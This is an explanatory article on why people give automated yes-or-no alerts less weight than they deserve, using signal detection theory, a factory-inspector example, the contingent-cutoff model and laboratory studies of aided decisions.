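# Why people under-use automated alerts, and what this does to human responsibility

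## What happens when a person decides with the help of an alert?

An automated alert is a machine's yes-or-no signal about whether an event is present, sent to a person who makes the final decision. Alerts are used in aircraft cockpits, industrial control rooms, cars, hospital monitors and word processors that underline misspelled words. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run experiments on alerts for half a century. A common result is that people respond to a good alert but give it less weight than it deserves, so person and machine together do worse than they could. This under-use also affects how much of the decision was the person's own, and therefore how responsible the person should be held for it.

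A quality inspector in a factory checks items one at a time. Defective items are longer only on average, so she may be unsure about a given item. A light above the item turns red when a measuring device classes it as defective and green when the device classes it as intact, but the device also makes mistakes. She looks at the item and the light, then presses Accept or Reject. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) adapted this scenario into a laboratory task for 60 students at Tel Aviv University, using rectangles on a screen in place of factory items. Each rectangle appeared at a new position, which made it hard to mark a critical length by holding a finger to the screen.

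### The inspector without the light

The lengths of the intact items form a bell-shaped curve when plotted. The lengths of the defective items form a second bell, further to the right, which overlaps the first. An item in the overlap could belong to either group. This is the basic idea of signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions under uncertainty. The signal is the event someone is looking for (here a defect), and noise is everything else. The evidence here is length; for a radiologist it might be how suspicious a shadow looks.

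The inspector can only choose a cutoff, the strength of evidence above which she declares a defect and rejects the item. Rejecting a defective item is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting an intact item is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. The last term is confusing in a factory because it refers to rejecting the idea that there is a defect, while the item itself is accepted.

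How often each outcome occurs depends on how far apart the two curves lie and on where she puts the cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves, counted in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and she is guessing. The larger it gets, the less they overlap. Nobody needs to see the curves to work it out, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough:

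d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give an example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The noise curve has a mean of 0 and the signal curve a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is at 0.5. Then 93.32 percent of signals and 30.85 percent of the noise lie above the cutoff. Since z(0.9332) is 1.5 and z(0.3085) is −0.5, d′ is 2, which matches the distance between the two means.

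If the cutoff moves up to 1.5, the hit rate drops to 69.15 percent and the false-alarm rate to 6.68 percent. The inspector now misses almost a third of the defects but rarely rejects an intact item. Her d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2, so she can tell defective items from intact ones as well as before and has only become less willing to reject. The percentage of correct answers doesn't separate sensitivity from willingness to reject. With equal numbers of intact and defective items, she is right about 81 percent of the time at a cutoff of 0.5 or 1.5 and 84 percent of the time at a cutoff of 1, although her sensitivity is the same at all three.

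The separation has practical uses. Quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors' cutoff changes, so remedies for failing eyesight or attention would not work. In the 1940s radiologists were alarmed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently, and different cutoffs turned out to be part of the reason.

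d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and researchers cannot check this with a yes-or-no task. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. The rectangle task avoids this problem because Douer and Meyer chose the distributions from which they drew the lengths. They could give one group of students a d′ of 1 and another a d′ of 2.3 by changing how much the distributions overlapped.

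The best cutoff depends on how common defects are and how serious each kind of mistake is. In the rectangle task, only 40 percent of items were defective, which favored rejecting fewer items. But students lost two points for letting a defect through and only one for rejecting an intact item, which favored rejecting more. These effects cancelled out, so the best cutoff for an unaided student was the point where the curves cross.

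### The light as a second detector

The light also relies on a measurement, two overlapping curves and a cutoff, but an engineer set the cutoff in advance. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) therefore models the operator and the alarm in a cockpit or control room as one detection system. Each monitors a noisy channel, and the two channels are partly correlated.

If the channels were identical, including their noise, the light would only repeat the inspector's mistakes and she could learn nothing from it. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people monitor a system alongside an alarm whose information overlapped with theirs completely, partly or not at all, and found that joint sensitivity fell as the overlap grew. Laboratory tasks tend to overstate how much an alert helps. Signal detection analyses of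 alerts usually treat the errors of person and machine as unrelated, but *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) points out that in practice an aid and its operator will often receive correlated information.

Sorkin and Woods also concluded that the cutoff that optimises an alarm's own hits and false alarms is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because their joint performance also depends on how the operator uses the alarm. Designers had missed this and usually set the cutoff to optimise the alarm alone.

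What should the inspector make of a red light? Suppose the device has a d′ of 2.3, as the better of Douer and Meyer's two did. It flags 87 percent of defective items and 13 percent of intact ones. In a batch of 100 that works out roughly like this:

| | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| 40 defective items | 35 (hits) | 5 (misses) |
| 60 intact items | 8 (false alarms) | 52 (correct rejections) |

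Hit and false-alarm rates are calculated along the rows of the table, but an inspector who has just seen a red light needs to know how often red lights are right, which is calculated down the column. About 35 of some 43 red lights are right, or 82 percent on the unrounded figures. A green light is right 91 percent of the time. These percentages are the alert's predictive values, the probabilities that an alarm, or the absence of one, is correct. For the weaker device, with a d′ of 1, they were 60 and 77 percent.

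Predictive value depends on how common defects are as well as on the device. If only one item in 100 is defective, the same better light turns red for 87 of the 100 defective items in a batch of 10,000 and for about 1,290 of the 9,900 intact ones, so only about 6 percent of the items it flags are defective. Most events that people install alarms for are similarly rare. Designers also tend to set the alarm's cutoff low, because a missed collision does more harm than a needless warning. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that well over half of alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts. An operator who ignores many of those alarms is not obviously making a mistake.

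### Acting on an alarm, trusting a silence

A sensible inspector rejects a very long item and accepts a very short one, whatever colour the light is. For items in between, red tips her towards rejecting and green towards accepting. In effect she has two cutoffs for length, a low one when the light is red and a high one when it is green. This is the contingent-cutoff model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 and which has become the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids. The distance between the cutoffs, called the cutoff difference, measures how much weight she gives the alert. She is ignoring the light if the difference is zero, and following it with hardly any regard for length if the difference is very large. The best value lies in between, and anyone who knows the alert's hit and false-alarm rates can calculate it.

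Bartlett and McCarley (2017) caution in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the aid will produce a cutoff difference in the data. Finding this difference therefore does not prove that the person holds two cutoffs in mind.

The cutoff difference has two parts, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance, in Joachim Meyer's narrow sense, is trusting a silence enough to do nothing. (The inspector's green light counts as a silence, as does the absence of a warning in a cockpit.) In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) measured compliance as how far an alarm lowers the cutoff people use without an alert, and reliance as how far a silence raises it, so the two add up to the cutoff difference.

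Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues note in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that undue compliance leads people to act when they should not, while undue reliance leads them to miss events that the machine also missed. For example, a radar operator may overlook a target because the computer has not highlighted it.

People's responses when an alert sounds and their reliance on it while it is silent also depend on different features of the alert. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on a target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In their first experiment, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms over 80 events. In the second, the alert had nearly the same sensitivity but a lower cutoff, and it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with this second alert, but they tracked the target better. That fits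 the idea that they could leave the traffic display alone while the alert was silent.

In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silences are. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3, helped by a red cue (the alarm) or a green one. As expected, compliance stayed the same whether green cues were right 75 or 95 percent of the time. But reliance depended on the red cues. Green cues were right 90 percent of the time in both groups used to test reliance, yet students relied on them when red cues were right 95 percent of the time and not at all when red cues were right 75 percent of the time. Perhaps false alarms are especially memorable, or perhaps people fear misses so much that any flaw in the aid discourages them from relying on it. The experiment could not distinguish between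 these explanations.

### Trust and use

Trusting a machine is different from using it, so these students' under-use of the green cue does not by itself show that they distrusted it, although much of the literature describes under-use that way. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. They treat use as behaviour and call it reliance, in a broader sense than Meyer's. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Someone may trust a machine and still not use it because they lack time, because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth, or because they are very confident in their own skill.

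An alert can still influence people who distrust it. In a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, Alberdi and colleagues found that the marks swayed readers' decisions, and that this could happen even when readers reported mistrusting the tool. People may also rely on an aid they know to be poor, simply to save effort for other work.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations across people between trust in a tool and use of it, and found them quite low on average, although some early studies had found that trust ratings predicted use very well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which studied AI advice rather than simple alarms, found a higher but still modest correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust questionnaire and the tendency to follow the system's recommendation.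 That leaves more than 80 percent of the variation unexplained. Agreement with a machine does not always show reliance on it, because the person may have reached the same answer alone, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out.

Several of the main papers on alerts use the word "trust" for something measured in behaviour. Meyer and Kuchar represent trust as the ratio of a person's actual cutoff difference to the best one, and count any ratio below 1 as too little trust. Douer and Meyer write that a person who gives the alert's indications too little weight "under-trusts" it. Wiczorek and colleagues speak of insufficient trust because their students discriminated less well with the image and cue together than the cue alone would have. The measurements are sound, but calling the behaviour a lack of trust assumes a cause. An inspector with a small cutoff difference might doubt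 the light, but she might equally think the light excellent and her own eyes better still, or be bad at combining the two. It is safer to keep "under-trust" for the attitude and to call the behaviour "under-use", which means giving an alert less weight than the best decision rule would. Over-use means giving it more.

Both words come from a pair that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced: disuse, the neglect or underutilisation of automation, and misuse, overreliance on it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, already treat "under-use" as another name for disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley were thinking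 largely of automation that people switch on or off, and they named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. With an alert, disuse and misuse are matters of degree, because the inspector always leaves the light on but lets it influence her less, or more, than it should.

Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and found that people gave worthless aids too much weight and valid ones too little. The second error is more puzzling. In Douer and Meyer's task, students who were poor at judging rectangles would have scored better with the good light if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light's colour. They could see after every trial whether they had been right, and they had money to gain.

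The inspector presses the button and answers for what leaves the factory, which is her role responsibility. This is separate from how much of the decision comes from her, which Douer and Meyer express as a human share from 0 to 100 percent. The human share is the part of the variation in her decisions that the light does not determine. If she gives a good light too little weight, she has a larger share in the outcome than she would under the best rule, and she makes more mistakes. A further question is whether she notices this, and whether the people who judge her afterwards do.

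## How far should an alert move a person's judgement?

Measuring under-use requires knowing the best way to use an alert. Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-cutoff model provides a benchmark. It takes signal detection theory's rule for a person working alone and applies it twice, using one probability of an event when the alert sounds and another when it is silent.

The factory inspector is the example throughout. Forty percent of her items are defective, her own d′ is 1, and the light's d′ is 2.3. She earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for a false alarm and loses 2 for a miss.

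### The best cutoff without the light

Some lengths are more common among defective items than among intact ones. The ratio of the two frequencies at a given length, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly that length points to a defect. The inspector should reject an item when the ratio is above a critical value, β:

β = (1 − p)/p × (V_correct rejection − V_false alarm)/(V_hit − V_miss)

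Here p is the probability of a defect and each V is the number of points for that outcome. The first fraction is the odds against a defect, 0.6/0.4 or 1.5. The second compares how many points a correct decision gains over a wrong one for intact and defective items. The difference is 2 points for an intact item (from −1 to +1) and 3 for a defective one (from −2 to +1), so the fraction is 2/3. The two effects cancel out, as before, and β is 1.

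To turn β into a length, measure from the point midway between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point is d′ times its distance from the midpoint. The best cutoff is therefore

c = ln(β)/d′

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the unaided inspector should put her cutoff at the midpoint. She will then be right about 69 percent of the time.

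### The best cutoffs with the light

The light changes only p. After a red light the probability of a defect is 82.3 percent instead of 40, and after a green one it is 8.7 percent, because green lights are right 91.3 percent of the time. Putting these into the formula gives:

- after red, β = (0.177/0.823) × 2/3 = 0.143, and ln(β) = −1.95
- after green, β = (0.913/0.087) × 2/3 = 7.0, and ln(β) = +1.95

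Her d′ is 1, so dividing by it leaves the cutoffs at −1.95 and +1.95. They differ by 3.9, which Douer and Meyer list as the best value for this pairing.

These cutoffs are far from both averages, which are −0.5 for intact items and +0.5 for defective ones. After a red light, she should accept an item only if it is at least 1.45 standard deviations shorter than the average intact item. After a green light, she should reject one only if it is at least that much longer than the average defective item.

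Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the β after an alarm more directly. It is the unaided β multiplied by the alert's false-alarm rate and divided by its hit rate, which here is 0.125/0.875, or 0.143 again. The event probability and the payoffs affect the β for an alarm and the β for a silence in the same way, so they cancel when the two are compared. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best distance between the two, measured in ln(β), therefore depends only on the quality of the alert. Rarer defects or more serious misses move both cutoffs together without changing the distance between them. The inspector's own sensitivity matters only for converting that distance into length. A colleague with a d′ of 2.3 should use cutoffs of about ±0.85 with the same light, since each extra bit of length gives her more information.

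When an alert goes off easily, its silence is more informative than its alarm and should move a person's judgement more. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, person and alert both have a d′ of 1, a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, and the alert has a rather low cutoff. The person's best cutoff without the alert is −0.69. An alarm should lower it to −1.32, a shift of about 0.6, while a silence should raise it to 0.31, a shift of 1.0.

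### What the wrong weight costs

Suppose the inspector moves her cutoffs in the right direction but only to −1 and +1, about half as far as she should. She now rejects 93.3 percent of the defective items that get a red light and 30.9 percent of those that get a green one. The light is red for 87.5 percent of defective items, so her hit rate is 0.875 × 0.933 + 0.125 × 0.309, or 85.5 percent. Because the example is symmetrical, she is right equally often about intact items. The same calculation for other cutoffs gives:

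| What the inspector does | Cutoffs (red, green) | Correct decisions | Points per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the light | 0, 0 | 69.1% | 26 |
| Gives it about half the best weight | −1, +1 | 85.5% | 65 |
| Always follows it | none | 87.5% | 70 |
| Uses it in the best way | −1.95, +1.95 | 87.8% | 71 |

If she gives the light half the best weight, she gets most of the gain over ignoring it, but she still does worse than if she had followed it without looking at the items. Over 10,000 items she would overrule the light about 970 times, correcting 386 of its mistakes and adding 585 of her own. At the best cutoffs she would overrule it only 156 times, correcting 93 mistakes and adding 63. She does better than the light alone only when her cutoffs are further out than about ±1.5, roughly three-quarters of the way to the best ones.

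In this example, always following the light lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points compared with using it perfectly, while ignoring it lowers accuracy by almost 19. Over-use does more harm than under-use if the inspector has a d′ of 2.3 and the light has a d′ of 1. She is then right 87.5 percent of the time if she ignores the light, 88.8 percent if she uses it perfectly and 69.1 percent if she always follows it. In general, as Meyer and Kuchar show, giving the alert too little weight pulls the pair's performance towards what the person could do alone, and giving it too much pulls it towards what the alert could do alone. The two together outperform the better of them alone only within a limited range of weights.

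Combining a person's judgement with an alert helps most when the two are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 2.3, each alone is right 87.5 percent of the time, and together they can reach 93.2 percent.

The reasons for using an alert well differ from the reasons for keeping a person in the decision. When an alert is far more accurate than the person, under-using it can make their decisions much worse, yet even perfect use barely improves on the alert alone. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that people fall furthest short of the best use with highly reliable alerts and on difficult tasks.

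### The most that person and alert can achieve together

The effective sensitivity is the d′ calculated from the pair's hit and false-alarm rates, as if they came from a single detector. For the inspector at her best cutoffs it is 2.33, slightly above the light's own 2.3.

Meyer and Kuchar worked out the highest possible effective sensitivity for many combinations of person and alert by computer, and then looked for a simple expression that came close:

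d′eff = √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3·d′H·d′A)

H stands for the human and A for the alert. The first two terms come from an older result for two independent detectors that pass on everything they measure. If the inspector could see the device's reading instead of a colour, the pair could reach √(1² + 2.3²), or 2.51, and be right 89.5 percent of the time. The last term accounts for the information lost when a yes-or-no signal replaces the reading. Meyer and Kuchar chose its 0.3 to fit their computed values, with a correlation of 0.998, rather than deriving it.

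The approximation is good to within a few hundredths in the cases here. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 give a combined d′ of 1.30, and two with a d′ of 2.3 give 3.0. For the inspector and her light, the approximation gives 2.37, slightly more than the exact 2.33. In the preprint of Douer and Meyer's paper, both sensitivities in the last term are squared. This must be a mistake, because two detectors with a d′ of 2.3 would then have a combined d′ of only 1.5, worse than either alone, whereas the paper's table gives 3.0. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the online supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, has the formula without the squares.

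The supplement also states that the formula holds when the alert's cutoff is the one that maximises the performance of the pair. Many real alerts have a lower cutoff. If an engineer lowers the light's cutoff by one standard deviation, the light catches 98 percent of defective items but also turns red for 44 percent of intact ones. The device is as sensitive as before, but the inspector's best possible effective sensitivity drops from 2.33 to about 1.83, and her accuracy to 79 percent. A researcher who compared her performance with the formula would blame her for a loss that the engineer caused.

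The right setting may also differ between users. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) had 47 people correct texts with a simulated spell-checker that sometimes missed errors and sometimes flagged correct words. The more helpful setting depended on the person's ability and the passage's difficulty. On the easier passages, the more able participants made 30 percent fewer errors when the spell-checker flagged words more readily. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that suited them better, so letting users choose may not give them the right one.

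### When ignoring alarms is right

If only 1 percent of items are defective, most of the light's alarms are false, as the earlier example showed. Only 6.6 percent are correct, calculated from unrounded figures.

Under the test that Botzer, Meyer and colleagues set out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, an inspector with only the alarm to go on should use the probability that it is correct to work out the expected points for responding and for not responding, then take the better option. With her payoffs, rejecting the item is better whenever alarms are right more than 40 percent of the time. She should therefore reject it if alarms are right 82 percent of the time, but not if they are right 6.6 percent of the time. With this light, alarms reach the 40 percent threshold when about 9 percent of items are defective.

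She has information besides the light, so the full model applies. The odds against a defect are now 99 to 1 and the unaided β is 66, so her cutoff without a light is 4.19. A red light should lower it to 2.24, and a green one should raise it to 6.13. Even with a red light, she should therefore reject only exceptionally long items. If she followed the best rule, she would act on about one alarm in 180.

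Her cutoff difference is still 3.9, the same as when 40 percent of items were defective, and she is giving the light its full weight, though an observer would probably conclude that she was ignoring it. This is a reason to be careful with studies that count how many alarms people ignore, because the count depends on both the weight people give the alert and how rare the event is.

When events are rare, even an excellent alert produces mostly false alarms. For example, if one case in 1,000 is an event, and an alert catches 99 percent of events but also goes off in 0.5 percent of other cases, about five out of six alarms are false. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) explained in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collision warnings in cars have the same problem.

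A driver may still be right to respond to alarms that are rarely correct, because a missed collision can be catastrophic. The inspector should also act on an alarm that is correct only 6.6 percent of the time if she loses more than about 27 points for a missed defect, instead of 2. A low rate of correct alarms doesn't settle whether people should respond unless we also have a figure for the harm done by each kind of error.

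### If nobody knows how good the alert is

All these calculations use the alert's true hit and false-alarm rates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the ideal user that such benchmarks require, who knows exactly how the machine's signals, the other evidence and the true answers are related. It argues that a definition of appropriate reliance must account for how little a real decision-maker may know.

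Douer and Meyer told their students that the two devices might differ in accuracy, and gave them 50 practice items with each. Each student therefore saw about 21 red lights from the better device, too few to tell reliably whether its red light was right 82 percent of the time or 70 percent.

Doubt of this kind lowers the weight a person should give an alert. If the inspector thinks her light is equally likely to have a d′ of 2.3 or of 1, she should average the hit rates and the false-alarm rates of the two possible lights. Her best cutoffs are then ±1.28, instead of the ±1.95 that would be best if she knew she had the better light. If she does have the better light, she would look like an under-user, though she made the best use of what she knew. This excuse weakens with experience, since she can see how often the light is right.

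The form of the information also matters. Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the cutoff of a warning light themselves. A third received the light's predictive values, a third its hit and false-alarm rates, and a third neither. None of the groups found the best setting, but the group that received predictive values came closest.

A person might also want more than a good result on average. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who wants a guarantee that using the machine will never be worse than ignoring it, for any quality the machine might plausibly have. Their main model is about estimating a number, with normally distributed errors, instead of a yes-or-no decision. If the machine's errors are unrelated or opposite to the person's, she needs only to be sure that its estimates follow the truth to some minimum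 extent, and then some small weight on them is safe. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guarantee exists only when

γ < δ × Var(φH | θ)/Var(φH)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's estimate and the truth. The fraction is the share of noise in φH, the person's own estimate of the true value θ. So the more the errors overlap, the better the machine's estimate must be, or the noisier the person's, to meet this standard. The standard is much more cautious than the one in the contingent-cutoff model, and someone who follows it will often give a machine less weight than they would under that model.

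### If person and alert make the same mistakes

Byun and Wilder also found that people's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of large language models. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The model of alerts assumes that the light's errors are unrelated to the inspector's, both among defective items and among intact ones.

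When a person's errors overlap with an alert's, the alert deserves less weight if it is the weaker of the two, but not always otherwise. Suppose the inspector has a d′ of 2.3, the light has a d′ of 1, and their evidence has a correlation of 0.3 within each group of items. Her best cutoffs then shrink from ±0.35 to about ±0.12, so she should hardly respond to the light.

The same correlation has the opposite effect for the original inspector, whose light is better than she is. The best cutoffs move out from ±1.95 to about ±3.3. Most of what she sees in an item is either already reflected in the light or misleading in the same way, so she has even less reason to overrule it. Correlation shifts the weight towards whichever source is better, so correlated errors cannot excuse someone who under-uses an alert much better than they are.

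Correlation reduces what the pair can gain. Even if the inspector could see the device's full reading, the best effective sensitivity in this example would fall from 2.51 to 2.32. In Elvers and Elrif's experiment, where participants also had a tracking task, the alarm did not always help more than it hurt, especially when person and alarm had much the same information. They thought such overlap was probably the more usual situation in real life.

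### If the person has other things to gain or lose

The inspector gains and loses the same points as the factory, and Meyer and Kuchar assume that the consequences of a mistake don't depend on what the alert indicated, but in many jobs they do. If a judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice and the defendant then commits a crime, the judge may be in more trouble than one who followed the advice and was wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds such a penalty to a model with a yes-or-no recommendation. In the model, the penalty makes people follow the recommendation more than their information warrants.

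Suppose the factory inspector loses 4 points instead of 2 when she misses a defect after a red light, while the factory's own loss stays the same. Her best cutoff after red moves from −1.95 to −2.46. Complying more is now better for her, but from the factory's point of view she over-uses the light. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often give the recommendation that people fear to overrule, or should give none when it is unsure.

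Other people's opinion can also make a person less willing to follow a machine. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), a worker who disagrees with a machine should switch to its answer whenever her confidence in her own is lower than the machine's accuracy. If an evaluator marks her down for relying on the machine, she should switch only when her confidence is lower still. With a machine that is right 85 percent of the time and a penalty equivalent to 10 points of accuracy, she would keep any answer she was at least 75 percent sure of.

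Almog tested this with 450 freelancers who sorted blurred images with help from a machine that was right 85 percent of the time. An evaluator's scores affected whether they would be hired again at double the pay. In one group, the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy, and workers switched to the machine's answer in about 30.5 percent of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often workers switched, the rate fell to 26.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. All the workers knew that the evaluator had instructions to judge them only on expected accuracy. Under-use can therefore be a sensible response to an incentive, even when the person has judged the machine correctly.

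### If looking and acting take time

The contingent-cutoff model leaves out the effort the inspector spends examining each item. When the light is this good, examining the items adds little, since the best rule earns her only 0.7 points more per 100 items than following the light blindly. If examining 100 items takes more effort than 0.7 points are worth to her, she should just follow the light. Meyer and Kuchar make the related point that even a fairly poor alert may be worth having if it saves people work.

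An alert may make a person less careful without making her decisions worse. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study people who receive advice and then choose how much more information to gather, where the cost of information is measured by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove. They find that when there are only two possible states, such as defective and intact, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, even if the person gathers less information, as long as she responds to the advice in the way that is best for her.

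With three possible states, advice can make decisions worse. In the paper's example, a treatment helps severely ill patients, helps low-risk patients slightly and harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor pays for diagnostic information before deciding. Advice can make her sure enough to decide without that information, and her treatment decisions then get worse on average. An alarm with several possible causes may be closer to this case than to the inspector's light.

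Time spent acting affects the inspector's cutoffs differently from time spent looking. If every rejection took time worth one point, both cutoffs should rise by about 0.8, to −1.13 and 2.76. She would comply with fewer alarms, but the difference between the cutoffs would stay at 3.9. Low compliance alone can therefore suggest under-use where there is none. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when they set an alarm's own cutoff.

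An alarm may also make people look more carefully. Meyer and Kuchar mention an earlier experiment whose data suggested that people discriminate differently with and without an alert, perhaps for this reason. If a red light doubled the inspector's d′ to 2, her best cutoff after red would be −0.97 instead of −1.95, because the same ln(β) is divided by a larger d′. If she used that cutoff, a researcher who assumed her d′ was still 1 would expect −1.95 and wrongly conclude that she was under-using the alert.

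## How far short of the best use do people fall?

People under-use alerts even when they have no good reason to. In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, participants knew how accurate an aid was and had nothing to lose by relying on it, yet they gained less than half of the available improvement.

### Orange or blue

Participants at Flinders University in Australia judged whether orange or blue dominated in square images made of tiny dots of the two colours. In a mostly orange image, each dot had a 52 percent chance of being orange, and in a mostly blue one, 48 percent. After some practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid. Each image stayed on the screen until they answered, and then they learned whether they were right. The researchers excluded five people whose d′ without the aid was below 0.5, which left 36 in each experiment.

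The aid gave its answer just before the image appeared. It was right 93 percent of the time (d′ = 3), and the instructions stated this percentage. A program produced each answer without analysing the image. It drew a random value from one of two overlapping bell curves, one for each true colour, and answered "orange" if the value was above zero. The aid's mistakes were therefore unrelated to the participants' mistakes, as the contingent-cutoff model assumes.

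In the first experiment, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second, they saw only the colour. The third repeated the first but added a running score, in which participants gained 5 points for each correct answer and lost 5 for each mistake.

| | Experiment 1 (colour and strength) | Experiment 2 (colour only) | Experiment 3 (colour, strength and points) |
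|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers alone | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct answers with the aid | 90% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Gain in d′ from the aid | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Shortfall in d′ from the better of person and aid alone | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shortfall in d′ from the best contingent cutoffs | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

People made about 16 mistakes per 100 images without the aid and 10 with it. The aid alone would have made only 7, and a person who used it in the best way would have made fewer still. Under-use is the gap between how people do with the aid and the best that person and aid could do together. A company that only compared its inspectors' results with and without the aid would find that it removed more than a third of their mistakes, and might never notice that they were using it badly.

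Participants could have reached a d′ of 3 with the least tiring strategy, copying the aid's answer without looking at the image. They averaged about 2.7 because the effort they put into overruling the aid made their answers worse. Laziness therefore does not explain the result, even though participants received a flat 10 Australian dollars and had little reason to try hard.

### Seven rules for combining two answers

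Bartlett and McCarley measured the shortfall by comparing participants' performance with the aid to what seven rules for combining a person's own judgement with the aid's would achieve. The third column below gives the d′ that each rule would produce for someone with a d′ of 2.2 on her own, which is roughly typical of these participants. The last column compares the participants' actual average with each rule, pooling all three experiments.

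| Rule | How the person decides | Combined d′ | Participants' d′ compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages her evidence and the aid's, giving more weight to the better source: √(d′H² + d′A²) | 3.72 | 1.00 lower |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the two with equal weights: (d′H + d′A)/√2 | 3.68 | 0.92 lower |
| Best contingent cutoff | Uses the best cutoff for each of the aid's two answers | 3.37 | 0.69 lower |
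| No/no | Answers "blue" only if she and the aid both think so | 3.23 | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever of the two is more sensitive | 3.00 | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93 percent of disagreements, because it is right 93 percent of the time | 2.93 | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement by chance | 2.55 | 0.27 higher |

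Only optimal and uniform weighting use the strength of the aid's evidence, so nobody could have followed them in the second experiment. The two methods give almost the same result here, so a person with the strength figures didn't need to know the exact weights to do well. She could have averaged the two sources and done far better than participants did.

People often use probability matching in guessing games. If a light is red 70 percent of the time, they guess red on about 70 percent of trials, although they would be right more often if they guessed red every time. Similarly, someone who knows that the aid is better than she is, and who ignores how sure she feels, should follow it in every disagreement.

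The participants' d′ was closest to the value that probability matching predicts. The remaining gap of 0.11 had a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.22, so it may be zero. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use probability matching to forecast roughly how well people will do with an aid, if the designers know the sensitivity of both the people and the aid.

It is less likely that people actually followed this rule. Someone who gives way to the aid in 93 percent of disagreements will answer very differently after "orange" than after "blue", and the participants' answers differed much less. When the researchers fitted the contingent-cutoff model to the data, the average cutoffs were −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", while the best cutoffs were −1.19 and 1.19. The difference between the cutoffs was 1.14 instead of 2.38, so by Meyer and Kuchar's ratio people gave the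 aid 48 percent of the weight they should have.

These average cutoffs do not explain the whole shortfall. A person with a d′ of 2.2 who used cutoffs of −0.54 and 0.60 on every trial would reach a combined d′ of about 3.0, but participants reached only about 2.7. One likely reason is that participants used different cutoffs. If one person ignores the aid and another uses the best cutoffs, their average performance is worse than that of a person with cutoffs halfway between theirs, so a mixed group does worse than its average cutoffs suggest.

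Another model fitted the data as well as the contingent-cutoff model. In it, each person follows the aid in a fixed proportion of disagreements, however sure she is of her own answer. The best fit had these proportions spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so some people almost never followed the aid and others almost always did. This model scored 2374 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and the contingent-cutoff model scored 2375. A difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model. The best-decides rule scored 2652 and the no/no rule 4120.

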